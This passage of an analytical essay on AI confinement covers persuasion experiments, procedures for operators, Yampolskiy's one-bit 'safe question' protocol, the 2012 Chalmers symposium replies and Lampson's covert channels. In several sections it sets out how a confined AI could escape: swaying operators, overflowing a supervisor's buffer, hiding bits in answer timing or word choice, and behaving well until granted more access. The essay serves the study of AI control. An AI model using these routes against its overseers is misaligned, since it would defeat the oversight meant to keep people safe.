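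Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

People can change their opinions without giving anything up, so experiments that ask them to act are closer to the operator's case. In the last of the four experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

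The petition studies found no correlation between how many opinions a version of the AI changed and how many signatures it obtained. The AI affected signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, and changed opinions mainly among those who did not. If the same is true of operators, one who already half believes that the AI should have more access is a greater risk than one whose mind the AI has changed.

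Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model had a hidden goal, and the researchers compared its effect with that of printed-style information cards that favoured one side. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, by amounts that varied with the country and with whether the subject was public policy, finance or health. The frequency of its manipulative language did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. A supervisor who scans an AI's messages for signs of manipulation may therefore misjudge whether the operator is being influenced.

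*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of online fraud, offers the closest parallel to an operator granting a request. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners without knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partner persuaded 18% (about four). The two partners recommended different apps for different reasons, so the gap may not be due only to whether the partner was an AI or a human.

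In all these experiments, people were paid or instructed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use, on any topic they liked. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely views are spread). One openly persuasive conversation on the subject moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much.

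The main obstacle to persuasion was a lack of opportunity. The persuasive chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the people assigned to it, despite changes to the platform that encouraged talk about economics. An operator who will discuss anything with a confined AI removes that obstacle, but most of it remains if the operator submits only a fixed list of engineering questions.

### From an opinion to an unauthorised act

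None of these experiments tested whether people would break a rule they had agreed to enforce. The people who signed petitions or installed an app had no orders against it and little to lose. An operator has instructions, colleagues and a job, and knows that the AI may be trying to get out. A 13-point shift in average agreement with a policy cannot be converted into a probability that an operator will let the AI out.

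The experiments could also understate the danger. Most lasted minutes, and the AI systems in them were well short of superintelligence. They measured averages, whereas a confined AI may need to succeed only once. Suppose an operator improperly grants a request in one conversation in a thousand, which is too rare for any of these experiments to detect. An operator who has 20 conversations per working day has about 5,000 in a year. If the conversations are independent, the chance that the operator improperly grants at least one request that year is more than 99%.

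This arithmetic supports the operator claim better than the games do, because it does not require an irresistible message. But it holds only if a single lapse by one person is enough to let the AI out, and the people who design the procedure can change that.

### Procedures for operators

Yudkowsky suggested several variants of his game in 2002 and left others to test them. In one, the AI must convince all or most of a committee. In another, the gatekeeper can physically release the AI but has no right to. A careful organisation would run a confined system more like either of these variants than like the game he played.

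If two people must approve every change of access and each errs once in a thousand conversations, the chance of an improper grant over 5,000 conversations is about 0.5%, compared with over 99% for one person. As with Drexler's redundant guards, this figure assumes that their errors are independent. They are not independent if both people read the same messages, or if the AI persuades the first, who then argues its case to the second, who will probably trust a colleague more than a machine. The second person should therefore judge the request on separate evidence, such as test results, without reading the conversation.

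An organisation can go further by ensuring that the people who read the AI's answers cannot change its access, and that those who can change its access never see the answers. This separation has to cover everyone physically able to help the AI escape. Yudkowsky's rules exclude the possibility that a real AI might escape by persuading "a night janitor with a cellphone", but a real organisation would have to guard against it. It would need to keep phones and other networked devices out of the room, and allow only people who need to read the screen near it.

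A compulsory delay between a request and a decision might also help, because persuasion fades. Yudkowsky's game removes this safeguard: if the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can skip to the end of it. The follow-up by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues took place months after the conversations, so it didn't measure how much persuasion fades within a few days. A delay would also achieve little if the operator kept talking to the AI during it.

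The most drastic measure is never to show operators free text. They might see only a number, a choice from a fixed list, or the result from a program that has checked the AI's answer. This gives the AI very little room to tailor its output to a particular reader, but it also rules out most of what people want from a conversation. A milder measure is to make the AI's messages shorter and slower, but in the debating experiments this only reduced the AI's persuasiveness to that of a very good human persuader.

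Someone must still be able to change these procedures, and will want to know how the AI has behaved before relaxing them. If that person relies on the operators' impressions, the AI can influence the decision through the operators. Fixed criteria, written before the AI produces any output, would limit its influence to the results those criteria measure.

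## Yampolskiy's AI confinement problem

Yampolskiy proposed ending conversation with the AI. Under the protocol in *Leakproofing the Singularity*, simple programs stand between the AI and its operators, and people receive only short answers to questions experts have approved in advance.

Yampolskiy's paper was a reply to Chalmers. In *Introduction*, the guest editor, Awret (2012), recalled agreeing with Chalmers at a conference in 2010 that Chalmers's ideas would suit a special edition of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The project grew to 26 commentaries in two issues. By Chalmers's count, about twelve dealt mainly with whether machines would reach or pass human intelligence, and only three with how people should manage it if they did. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote one of those three, on the leakproof singularity.

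### Lampson's words in a new setting

Yampolskiy defined the AI confinement problem as the challenge of keeping an AI in an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, by legitimate or covert channels, unless the confinement authority has authorised the exchange. An AI that gets around this restriction has escaped. Much of the vocabulary is Lampson's:

| | Lampson | Yampolskiy |
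|---|---|---|
| What people confine | Any program that a customer borrows | An AI |
| Who sets the limits | The customer | The confinement authority |
| What must not happen | The program passes the customer's data to its owner | The AI exchanges information with the outside without permission |
| Channels | Storage, legitimate, covert | Legitimate, covert |
| Name for a failure | Leak | Escape |

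The new definition drops storage channels as a separate class, which makes little difference because most security researchers had long counted them as covert. Replacing "leak" with "exchange" matters more, because Lampson worried only about data going out, while an exchange can run in either direction. The new definition therefore also covers Chalmers's worry about information leaking in.

A later mathematical paper, *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), treats Yampolskiy's problem as a generalisation of Lampson's and separates two requirements. A contained machine must not leak classified information through the way it computes, or through its answers. For example, a tax service violates the first requirement if it returns the right figure but leaks data through file locks, and the second if it hides a salary in its bill.

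The definition works less well when the AI targets the authority itself. Suppose an AI persuades the head of the laboratory to connect it to the internet. The head has authorised the exchange, so under the definition the AI has not escaped. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers let him out this way, knowingly and voluntarily. A confinement scheme therefore also needs rules about what the authority may authorise, and Yampolskiy's rule was that nobody should ever release the AI.

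### Who borrowed from whom

Vinge's essay argues against confinement without citing Lampson. Chalmers, in his 2012 reply to the commentators, found it "especially interesting" that the issue had antecedents in Lampson's note, which suggests that he too had come to the problem independently of Lampson. The debate over confining a superhuman machine had gone on for about two decades with little help from the engineers working to confine ordinary programs.

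Yampolskiy also drew on writers about AI. He took the idea of a leakproof world from Chalmers, and elsewhere he credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the idea of an AI that only answers questions. He and Vinge both credited Drexler with proposing to confine superhuman machines, although the sealed laboratories in Drexler's book were for assemblers.

Using Lampson's terms let Yampolskiy draw on decades of work on finding covert channels and measuring their capacity. It also left him with Lampson's problem of not knowing whether a list of channels is complete.

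The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, drew a different lesson from the same history. In reply to people who thought it too early to work on the safety of machines that might be decades away, MIRI (2014) cited covert channels as a precedent, because researchers had studied them successfully for decades before anyone saw them used in a real attack. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research*, had already raised Lampson's note when asking Schell, a veteran of military computer security, for examples of research begun ten or twenty years before it was needed.

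The precedent is weaker than it looks. Muehlhauser asked Millen when the first real attack took place, and Millen replied that we might never know. Such leaks are hard to notice, so a lack of known attacks is poor evidence that none happened. Lampson also foresaw a kind of attack on computers that people already used, whereas anyone planning to confine a superintelligence must guess what the machine will be like. Although researchers started early, they still have no general way to close every channel on a shared machine. Their record gives reason to expect that early work will clarify the problem, but not that it will solve it.

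### Levels of communication

There are many levels of communication between total silence and open conversation. Near the strict end, people ask the AI a small number of multiple-choice questions. MIRI slides on AI containment cite Yampolskiy's paper and describe this as the strictest possible policy. Operators could start there and loosen the limits level by level. They can also limit input and output separately. Chalmers's unattended simulations would let out a few statistics and let nothing in. A question with two permitted answers lets a sentence in and one bit out, while a chat window carries text both ways.

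The obvious reason for operators to move an AI to a looser confinement level is that it has behaved well at a stricter one. Relying on good behavior has the same weakness as Chalmers's plan for release in stages, because an AI whose goals require more access can behave well until it has enough.

In Live Science's *Humanity Must 'Jail' Dangerous AI to Avoid Doom, Expert Says*, Yampolskiy calls it a "Catch-22" that people cannot fully test their security until a superintelligence exists, but need working security to develop one safely. He thought the best course was to confine AI systems less capable than humans and to update the measures as the systems improved.

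Operators relax the limits on a system as they come to trust it, but each more capable system needs tighter limits than the one before. If a laboratory has used a system for two years without trouble and then installs its successor under the same relaxed limits, it is trusting the new system because of the old one's record.

### Supervisors with no power to release

Yampolskiy wanted all supervision, maintenance and interaction with the AI to go through unintelligent programs that had no option to release it. Unlike a person, such a program can't be swayed by flattery or an offer to cure a sick relative. This prevents the kind of persuasion that worked on Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, at least as long as no person can overrule the program.

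Lampson's rules of masking and enforcement are easy to apply when a question has only two permitted answers. The authority fixes both answers before the AI sees the question, and the supervising program passes on one of them and discards everything else. The program must also control when the answer appears, because if the AI could choose which second of an hour to reply in, the timing could carry almost 12 more bits (log₂ 3,600). The program should deliver every answer at a set time and choose one at random if the AI has not replied by then, so that silence does not become a third answer.

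One objection is that the AI, though unable to persuade a simple program, may still exploit it with an input that the programmers did not expect. For example, a supervisor program might set aside 100 characters of memory for an answer and copy in whatever arrives without checking the length. A longer answer would overwrite neighbouring memory, which may hold data that determine what the supervisor does next. For decades, attackers have used this error, called a buffer overflow, to take over programs.

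The danger depends on how much the supervisor has to read. A program that reads a single bit has only two possible inputs, and an engineer can test both. A program that accepts a page of text has more possible inputs than anyone could test, so only a proof like seL4's could show that it handles them all safely. Simple supervisors and short answers therefore work better together than either does alone. But a program that only relays a bit cannot check whether the answer is good advice, so whoever chose the question has to judge that.

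Maintenance is harder to hand over to unintelligent programs. They can restart a machine or record its temperature, but someone has to replace a failed disk, and anyone who can do that can also carry the disk away. Yampolskiy's rule removes the software option to release the AI, but people with physical access to the hardware could still release it.

### Modules the AI can run but not read

Another part of the protocol would give the AI encrypted modules that it could run but not inspect. For example, an AI that designs chemicals might need to know whether a design resembles a nerve agent. The AI could read the descriptions of nerve agents in an ordinary checking program, but an encrypted program could return "yes" or "no" without exposing them.

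Homomorphic encryption, which the MIRI slides list among the expensive strategies, is a method for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting them. The intermediate steps of the calculation are unintelligible without a key, which the operators keep somewhere else.

Encryption hides how a module works, but the AI can still learn from the results the module returns. If the AI may submit unlimited designs, it can change one detail at a time and find where the result changes. If a module screens the AI's own answers, the AI could likewise keep redrafting until one passed. Operators would have to limit the number of runs as well as hide the code.

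Yampolskiy did not want the security of communication to depend on this kind of secrecy. He believed his protocol was verifiably secure against information leaks even if the AI had a full description of it. Cryptographers similarly assume that an enemy knows everything about a cipher except the key. A one-bit channel can meet this standard because an AI that knows the rules still has only two answers to choose from. Yampolskiy's claim covers only leaks, and only when people have implemented the protocol correctly.

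### Safe questions

Yampolskiy believed that open-ended questions invite social engineering and other attacks. As an alternative, he proposed safe questions, which have restricted answers and which a human could answer without the AI's help.

Yampolskiy's example is a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years of hard work to develop and test. The scientist thinks they are equally likely to be the one that works, and asks the AI which to try first.

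If the first choice is right, the cure arrives after three years. If it is wrong, the scientist moves on to the other and has the cure after six. Choosing by coin toss gives an average wait of 4.5 years. A truthful and correct AI cuts this to three, and a malicious one raises it to six. If q is the probability that the AI names the right cure, the expected wait in years is

3q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − 3q.

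The scientist gains by following the AI whenever q is above one half, and can always return to an average of 4.5 years by ignoring it and tossing a coin. Even the worst answer only causes a delay that bad luck could have caused. Yampolskiy compared the AI to a very lucky guesser on a multiple-choice test.

He gave three reasons for calling the question safe: the two answers are equally probable, a human could find the answer unaided, and the answer fits in a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. The need for equal probabilities is the least obvious of these. It matters because a scientist with no preference between the cures gives up nothing by letting the AI choose. If one cure looks more promising, following the AI may mean abandoning the better bet:

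| Chance that the favoured cure works | Average wait without the AI | Years saved if the AI is right | Years lost if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 years | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 3.9 years | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 3.3 years | 0.3 | 2.7 |

At 90%, the scientist should follow the AI only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. The less people know about which option is better, the less they have to trust the AI before its advice is worth taking.

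A bounded loss can still be large. If the disease kills 100,000 people a year, waiting an extra year and a half for the cure means 150,000 more deaths. The bound also depends on the example's assumptions that people devised both cures, that exactly one works, and that the tests will show which. If instead ten treatments would pass the tests, but one caused harm years later that the tests did not detect, scientists trying them in random order would reach the harmful one first only one time in ten. A malicious AI could name it every time, so its answer could do more than delay a cure.

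### How many questions qualify

Critics of the protocol doubt that people can find safe questions about important problems. The restrictions rule out most of what people would want from a superintelligence. It cannot suggest a third cure that nobody has thought of, or explain why the first one fails. It can only save time on work that people could have finished without it.

The AI's answer can still save considerable time. Suppose chemists have 1,024 compounds, exactly one of which works, and can test one a day. Testing in random order takes 512.5 days on average. If the AI names the right compound, the search takes one day. If it names a wrong one, the chemists waste a day and then search the other 1,023, for an average total of 513 days. A lie therefore adds half a day. For a search among N candidates, a correct answer saves (N − 1)/2 tests on average and a wrong one adds half a test, regardless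 of N.

The answer now carries ten bits instead of one, which is still very little. The stricter requirement is that all 1,024 compounds must be safe to test and the test must be reliable, since a malicious AI can pick any of them. Searches like this are common in chemistry, engineering and mathematics, where candidates are often slow to find but quick to check. The objection is stronger in medicine and policy, where a mistake may take years to show.

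Yampolskiy suggested that a group of experts could review each question before anyone put it to the AI. Without the AI's help, the experts would have to decide that the options were about equally likely to succeed and that none would do harm. They should reject the question "Should we connect you to the internet?" even though a person could give its one-bit answer unaided, because a wrong "yes" would be far worse than a delay.

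They would also have to look at questions in sequence. Twenty two-way choices about the direction of a research programme, each with equally likely and harmless answers, lead to one of about a million possible programmes (2²⁰). People tossing coins would reach any particular programme about once in a million attempts, while an AI that answered all twenty questions could steer them to it deliberately. Each question might pass Yampolskiy's test even though the whole series gave the AI far more influence than a guesser is likely to have.

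### Pressure to relax the rules

People may also loosen the rules gradually. After five years of correct answers about which cure to try first, a laboratory will find it hard to explain to patients why it may not ask the AI for a reason or a third option. Each request is small, and the AI's record supports granting it. A malicious AI could encourage this by telling the truth, without hiding anything in its answers.

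Any plan to loosen an AI's limits in stages is exposed to pressure to loosen them further. A schedule of levels at least makes each relaxation a formal decision that others can review, instead of a habit that nobody notices. But the people deciding will know the benefits of a looser level and can only guess at the danger. The pressure will be greater if a rival laboratory is already asking its AI open questions.

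The AI cannot use the one-bit channel to argue for its own release or describe what it would do with more access. Any argument for relaxing the rules has to come from people, who can examine it without suspecting that the AI wrote it. They may still be wrong, because the record they rely on consists entirely of the AI's answers.

### Delay, and whether ever to release

Yampolskiy doubted that long-term, secure confinement was possible. He hoped the protocol would give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. This view is compatible with his claim that the communication protocol is verifiably secure, because confinement can fail through hardware flaws, staff mistakes or rule changes even if the one-bit channel itself is secure.

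His later work with Kaj Sotala gives confinement a similar role. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals, places it among the most promising medium-term measures, along with regulation and AIs that only answer questions. The survey's long-term list consists of teaching machines human values and building them to think like people. The confinement chapter in Yampolskiy's 2015 book, *Artificial Superintelligence*, has a more hopeful title, "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem (and Solution)".

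The aim of delaying escape is hard to reconcile with the rule that nobody should ever release the AI. If confinement will probably fail, the AI will eventually get out despite the rule, at a time people did not choose. The rule makes more sense as an instruction to those running the container not to treat any evidence from inside it as grounds for opening it. An AI that knows it will never be released also gains less by pretending to be harmless, so its behaviour in tests would be somewhat more informative, but it would have more reason to look for another way out.

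Chalmers called the article excellent and said he had little to add to its analysis, but he was not sure he agreed with the rule. He thought it was probably inevitable that, as technology progressed, someone would produce an unconfined AI+. If so, it is presumably better for the first one to be benign. A laboratory that kept its system confined despite believing it benign might allow someone less careful to release a worse one first.

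Chalmers's argument depends on two assumptions that he did not try to establish. The first is that the laboratory has good reason to believe its AI is benign, although most of its evidence comes from a system that may have been trying to pass its tests. The second is that being first makes a lasting difference, for example because a benign AI could help people guard against later ones. Otherwise, releasing the system would add to the risk without reducing the danger from the next one. Yampolskiy's rule is safer when the evidence is poor and rivals are far behind, and Chalmers's doubt carries more weight as the evidence improves or rivals catch up. A laboratory that used its extra time well would have better evidence, but its rivals would also be closer by then.

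## Other replies in the 2012 symposium

Of the symposium papers, Chalmers described only Yampolskiy's as an analysis of the leakproof singularity. The other two papers on managing a singularity, by Ben Goertzel and Robin Hanson, proposed alternatives to confining the machine. Three more were about what a singularity would be like, three about consciousness, three about personal identity, and two about links to science fiction and theology. The rest were mostly about whether a singularity would happen.

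The contributors included nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers, one of whom was Yampolskiy. Chalmers lists the other contributors' fields, which range from economics and physics to psychiatry but do not include computer security.

The commentators' lack of attention to confinement is weak evidence of what they thought of it. By Chalmers's count, about seven flatly rejected the idea of a singularity, so they had no reason to discuss how to contain one. Others wrote about different parts of a long article. Steinhart (2012), for example, imagined a series of gods in which each designs a greater one, in *The Singularity: Beyond Philosophy of Mind*. Chalmers also counted about fifteen contributors who endorsed the singularity or discussed it sympathetically, and only one of them wrote mainly about confinement. This suggests that confinement was a minority interest even among people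 who took superintelligence seriously.

Several others raised points that matter for confinement while writing about something else.

### Whether a sealed-off AI could become intelligent

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen called his commentary "A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out". The title refers to a philosophical thought experiment about a brain that has no body and gets all its experiences from a computer. According to Awret, Heylighen thinks a brain is inseparable from its immediate environment, and that confining an AI to a virtual environment would greatly reduce its abilities. He also thinks nobody could successfully simulate human senses, which evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

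If Heylighen is right, isolation limits how intelligent an AI can become as well as what it can reach. A sealed world would then be safer than Chalmers feared, because its inhabitants would never become capable enough to work out what would make their observers release them. This weakens the claim that confinement is impossible. But the sealed world would also produce less of value, which supports the claim that confinement is useless.

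Chalmers answered that if intelligence needs a body and a culture, builders could give the AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural surroundings. He conceded that such a simulation might take more resources than simulating a brain alone. Replying to another sceptic, Arkady Plotnitsky, he made a rough estimate that allowed an extra century for embodiment and interaction with an environment.

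Heylighen also suggested that an AI without values would lack something it needed to keep improving, so an intelligence explosion would slow down and level off. Chalmers replied that Heylighen's only reason was that values require a rich environment, which is no obstacle to an AI that has one.

These answers work as a defence of the intelligence explosion, which was Chalmers's subject at that point in his reply, but they help his leakproof world much less. An AI in a robot body is not isolated, so a leakproof world would need simulated surroundings, and its builders would have to make them rich without revealing anything about themselves. The easiest way to give a simulated society a culture is to copy languages, customs and institutions from real ones, but the inhabitants learn something about people from each copy.

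Large language models have since become highly capable without bodies, which counts against a strong version of Heylighen's view. But they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so their intelligence did not develop in isolation. This suggests that an AI depends more on culture than on having a body.

In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) supports Chalmers on embodiment. He argues that even if sophisticated thought requires a body, a virtual body in a detailed simulation may be enough. The paper is about how a superhuman mind might outgrow philosophical puzzles about the self, and it does not discuss containers. But it argues that any being that investigates the world rationally has to distinguish how things seem from how they are, and can therefore wonder whether something is systematically deceiving it. If so, Chalmers's builders cannot prevent an intelligent inhabitant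 from considering that they might exist, even if they withhold the evidence.

### What observers would see

Chalmers's plan also requires people to watch the simulated world and judge whether its inhabitants are benign. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) doubted that outsiders could follow events there for long.

Hutter, an AI researcher, distinguished two kinds of explosion. In an outward explosion, a growing amount of matter becomes computers, and people soon compete with the machines for resources. In an inward explosion, the amount of matter stays fixed while the computers made from it become more efficient. An inward explosion is closer to what a sealed world might contain, and Hutter did not think it would threaten outsiders.

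The simulated world would, however, soon become too fast for outsiders to understand. They could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall steadily further behind. If the simulated world ran a thousand times faster than the real one, a recording made over one real day would take about 2.7 years to watch at a natural pace. Hutter expected that the recording equipment would eventually fail to keep up, and outsiders could then measure only coarse statistical or physical properties.

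Hutter also gave a reason why the recordings might look meaningless. A society that runs on computers has good reasons to compress its information, such as saving memory. A better method could use any pattern left in a compressed file to shorten it further, so a file that nobody can shorten has no patterns left and looks like random noise. The argument is weaker for people who own the computer, because they also have the programs that the inhabitants use to read their files. They could decode a file, though they might not understand its contents.

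The inhabitants might slow down and explain themselves as fast as a human brain can follow. Observers would then understand only what the inhabitants had chosen to tell them, which is poor evidence for deciding whether to release them.

Chalmers was somewhat more inclined than Hutter to think that outsiders would notice an intelligence explosion, though he agreed that they were unlikely to observe the whole process. He wrote that an inward explosion would probably have effects outside, and that an outward one might involve a brief period of interaction with people, or else their sudden death. Hutter also argued that inhabitants would notice nothing if everything in their world sped up equally. Chalmers expected that some processes would not speed up, so inhabitants would have something to compare against, and that improved algorithms would make a visible difference.

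Chalmers's answer offers little reassurance to someone running a sealed world. The seal is meant to prevent effects outside, so an observer who learns of an explosion from those effects learns of it only after the seal has failed.

Hutter's own assumptions suggest a better answer. In his scenario, computing power keeps growing because factories outside build new machines from the inhabitants' blueprints. He thought an intelligence explosion implausible with fixed computing power, even if the inhabitants improved their algorithms. People running a sealed world can refuse to build the new machines and can set the simulation to a speed they can follow. Hutter did not propose this as a safety measure, and his view about fixed computing power is only an opinion. A large improvement in algorithms could still surprise the observers, but they could check a limit on hardware much more easily than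 the inhabitants' intentions.

Hutter also expected people to value virtual lives less once they became easy to copy. He wrote that it might then be ethically acceptable to freeze, slow down, modify or even kill AIs that were abundant or had backups. Chalmers had called switching off a world of conscious inhabitants a form of genocide, and Hutter believed that any sufficiently intelligent system is conscious. The two therefore disagreed about what these lives are worth, and Chalmers did not pursue the disagreement in his reply. Hutter's argument is stronger as a prediction about attitudes than as a moral defence, because a life does not obviously matter less to the one living it when replacements are easy to make.

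### If people are the simulated ones

Jesse Prinz, a philosopher, put humanity inside the container. As Chalmers reports it, his argument begins with Nick Bostrom's simulation argument:

1. If a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already, and superintelligent beings have created far more simulated people than there are unsimulated ones.
2. We are therefore probably simulated.
3. If we built an AI++, it would threaten our makers.
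4. Our makers are therefore likely to destroy us before we can build one.

Chalmers had predicted superintelligence only in the absence of "defeaters", such as a catastrophe that prevents it. Prinz concludes that one such catastrophe is predictable.

Chalmers had some sympathy for Bostrom's argument but rejected its last step. He expected superintelligent scientists to run most of their simulations unattended, to gather statistics. If these scientists could also devise ways to stop leaks, an AI++ inside an unobserved world would pose little danger to them, and they would have no need to destroy it.

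This reply shows that the makers might have little to fear, but their simulations could still be unsafe to live in. The makers could destroy a world without watching it, by writing a simple program that halts any simulation whose inhabitants build computers above a certain size, much as Yampolskiy wanted unintelligent programs to supervise a confined AI. Such a rule would be easy to add, so they might include it even if they trusted their other defences. But a rule that halted every world on the verge of superintelligence would ruin the statistics for anyone who wanted to study what happens next.

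If the makers of a simulated world followed Chalmers's 2010 advice, they would slow a dangerous world down instead of ending it. Its inhabitants would never notice, so even cautious makers need not cause the catastrophe Prinz predicted.

The inhabitants of a world that people build could reason as Prinz does. If they suspect that their makers destroy any society close to creating an AI++, they have a motive to conceal their progress. A policy of destroying dangerous worlds could therefore make observation less reliable, even if nobody told the inhabitants about the policy.

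### A guardian with access to everything

Confining one AI does not protect people from another that someone else has left unconfined. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed addressing this by giving a single AI far more access to the world than any confinement scheme would allow.

In the symposium paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel presented an "AI Nanny" as one way humanity might choose to delay a singularity, either forever or until people understood it better. The AI Nanny would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include preventing technologies that threatened its work, helping to abolish disease and scarcity, and handing over control to a more intelligent AI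 within 200 years. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.

His case for building it has five premises:

1. Nobody can practically halt the advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
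3. People will become less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters.
4. A Nanny is significantly easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good singularity.
5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

Chalmers thought the AI Nanny idea deserved serious consideration but expected the Nanny to arrive too late. Building one is harder than building an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time a Nanny is ready, a more intelligent ordinary AI will probably exist. If developers produce a new level of AI every two years and turning a system into a Nanny takes three, each Nanny will arrive a year after a system that can outwit it. An enormous worldwide project might get ahead of everyone else, but Chalmers doubted that such co-ordination was feasible. He warned that a single breakaway project could leave the world worse off than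 if nobody had tried.

Goertzel had considered a similar objection, that the Nanny might fail to recognise and stop a technology more intelligent than itself. He compared the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. The comparison assumes that the Nanny is already in charge and that only humans are trying to get past it, which is what Chalmers questioned.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed the fourth premise. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, they held that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making any AI friendly to humans. If so, the Nanny cannot give people time to solve those problems, because they have to solve them first.

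Goertzel's own answers partly support this objection. He admitted he had no perfect way to specify the Nanny's goals. He wanted it to stay open to having misunderstood them, but conceded that it might misunderstand that instruction too. He therefore wrote that people should get a feel for the system before giving it too much power. In practice, they would have to test it under restrictions, and a Nanny with the wrong goals could behave well until it controlled the robots. The proposal therefore depends on confinement working for at least as long as the tests last.

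### Contracts instead of barriers

Hanson, an economist, thought that law could do much of what others wanted barriers or built-in values to do. He saw conflict between people and more capable machines as a form of ordinary conflict between generations. Older people already depend on younger, more capable people to honour pensions and other promises, and the younger people mostly do. People could likewise save for their old age and pay AIs to preserve some of their loyalties, as long as courts strictly enforced the contracts. The payments could become large, since $1,000 invested at 5% a year grows to about $131,500 in a century.

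Chalmers made two objections, both based on an AI+ being much more powerful than people. Humans might not be able to offer enough to outweigh what an AI+ could gain by breaking the agreement. It was also unclear whether an AI+ would have much reason to respect human law, and he pointed to how invading societies have treated indigenous ones. He concluded that Hanson's approach would still depend on giving AI systems suitable values and motives.

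Hanson offers a reason for AIs to obey the law even if they don't care about people. In a blog post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, he recommended that humans and machines keep the peace with each other through the same institutions that each group uses among its own members. AIs that relied on contracts with one another would then hesitate to cheat people, because that could weaken a system they needed themselves. This is a partial answer to Chalmers's second objection. It fails if one AI is so powerful that it needs no partners, or if the AIs can exclude people from the law's protection without endangering their own agreements, as invaders have often done.

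Even where the law works, it cannot punish a breach that nobody detects, and Lampson noted that leaks generally leave no trace. Contracts therefore suit AIs that trade openly better than one that might be passing information through a covert channel.

A confined AI also has little reason to co-operate, because it has no property to lose and no way to spend wages. The most obvious thing its operators could offer is more access to the outside world, so a contract would make the barrier itself negotiable.

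## Where Lampson's program and a superintelligent agent differ

Yampolskiy described AI confinement in Lampson's terms, but Lampson's tax service has an owner outside who is waiting for stolen salaries. A superintelligence may have no such accomplice, and the people most exposed to it are the ones who read its answers. Some of the differences help the people running the container:

| | Lampson's service | A confined superintelligence | Effect on confinement |
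|---|---|---|---|
| What people protect | The customer's data | The outside world and the operator's judgement | Harder |
| Who receives a leak | The owner, who knows the code | Perhaps nobody, or the authorised reader | Easier against hidden signals, harder against persuasion |
| Whom the rules trust | The customer | The operators, whom the AI may target | Harder |
| What people can work out in advance | The bill | Not the answer | Harder |
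| What bad service leaves behind | Evidence | Possibly nothing | Harder |
| Memory between calls | Easy to prevent | Easy to erase, though traces survive elsewhere | Somewhat harder |
| How it finds a channel | Its author plans ahead | It can search while it runs | Harder |
| Who controls the code and the machine | Other people | Usually the operators | Easier |

### Secrets and judgement

Keeping salaries from outsiders is a problem of confidentiality, whereas protecting an operator's decisions from corruption is a problem of integrity. Noninterference, the strictest standard for confidentiality, does not help with the second problem because it would require the operator to make the same decision whatever the AI answered, which would make consulting the AI pointless.

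Lampson's rules also depend on the customer's judgement, for example about which programs to trust. Lampson could take that judgement for granted because a tax service just returns a figure and doesn't argue with the customer. An AI that can hold a conversation may persuade the customer to set weaker rules.

The AI's lack of an accomplice makes it easier to confine. Varying the system load leaks nothing if no program that knows the code is measuring the delays. A laboratory can also give the AI its own computer, so that it doesn't share a machine with strangers' programs, as programs did on Lampson's time-sharing systems. But the AI needs neither a code nor an accomplice to send the operator a persuasive message, because the operator can understand it directly.

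The operators usually also control the AI's code, whereas Lampson's customer could not read the service's code. They can pause the AI, or copy it and put the same question to a thousand copies. Reading the code helps less than it would with an ordinary program, because a neural network consists mostly of numbers that nobody wrote. Schroeder de Witt points out that learnt agents generally have no complete specification of their behaviour, which makes exhaustive certification difficult.

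### Why nobody can mask an answer

Masking works for a bill because the customer can calculate it without the service's help, by multiplying $2 by 40 employees. Lampson did not need to mask the tax figure, since it goes to the customer, who already knows the salaries. With a superintelligence, the answer is the dangerous output. To mask it, the operator would have to work out the answer before asking the question, and so would not need the AI.

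Operators can control part of an AI's answer. Under Yampolskiy's protocol, they fix the list of permitted answers, and the AI only chooses among them. If the AI writes a page of prose, they can fix the subject and length, but the AI controls nearly everything else. Checking the page for accuracy does not stop the AI from hiding information in its choice of words. If the page has 100 places where two wordings would be equally accurate, the AI can hide 100 bits in it, enough for three nine-digit identity numbers.

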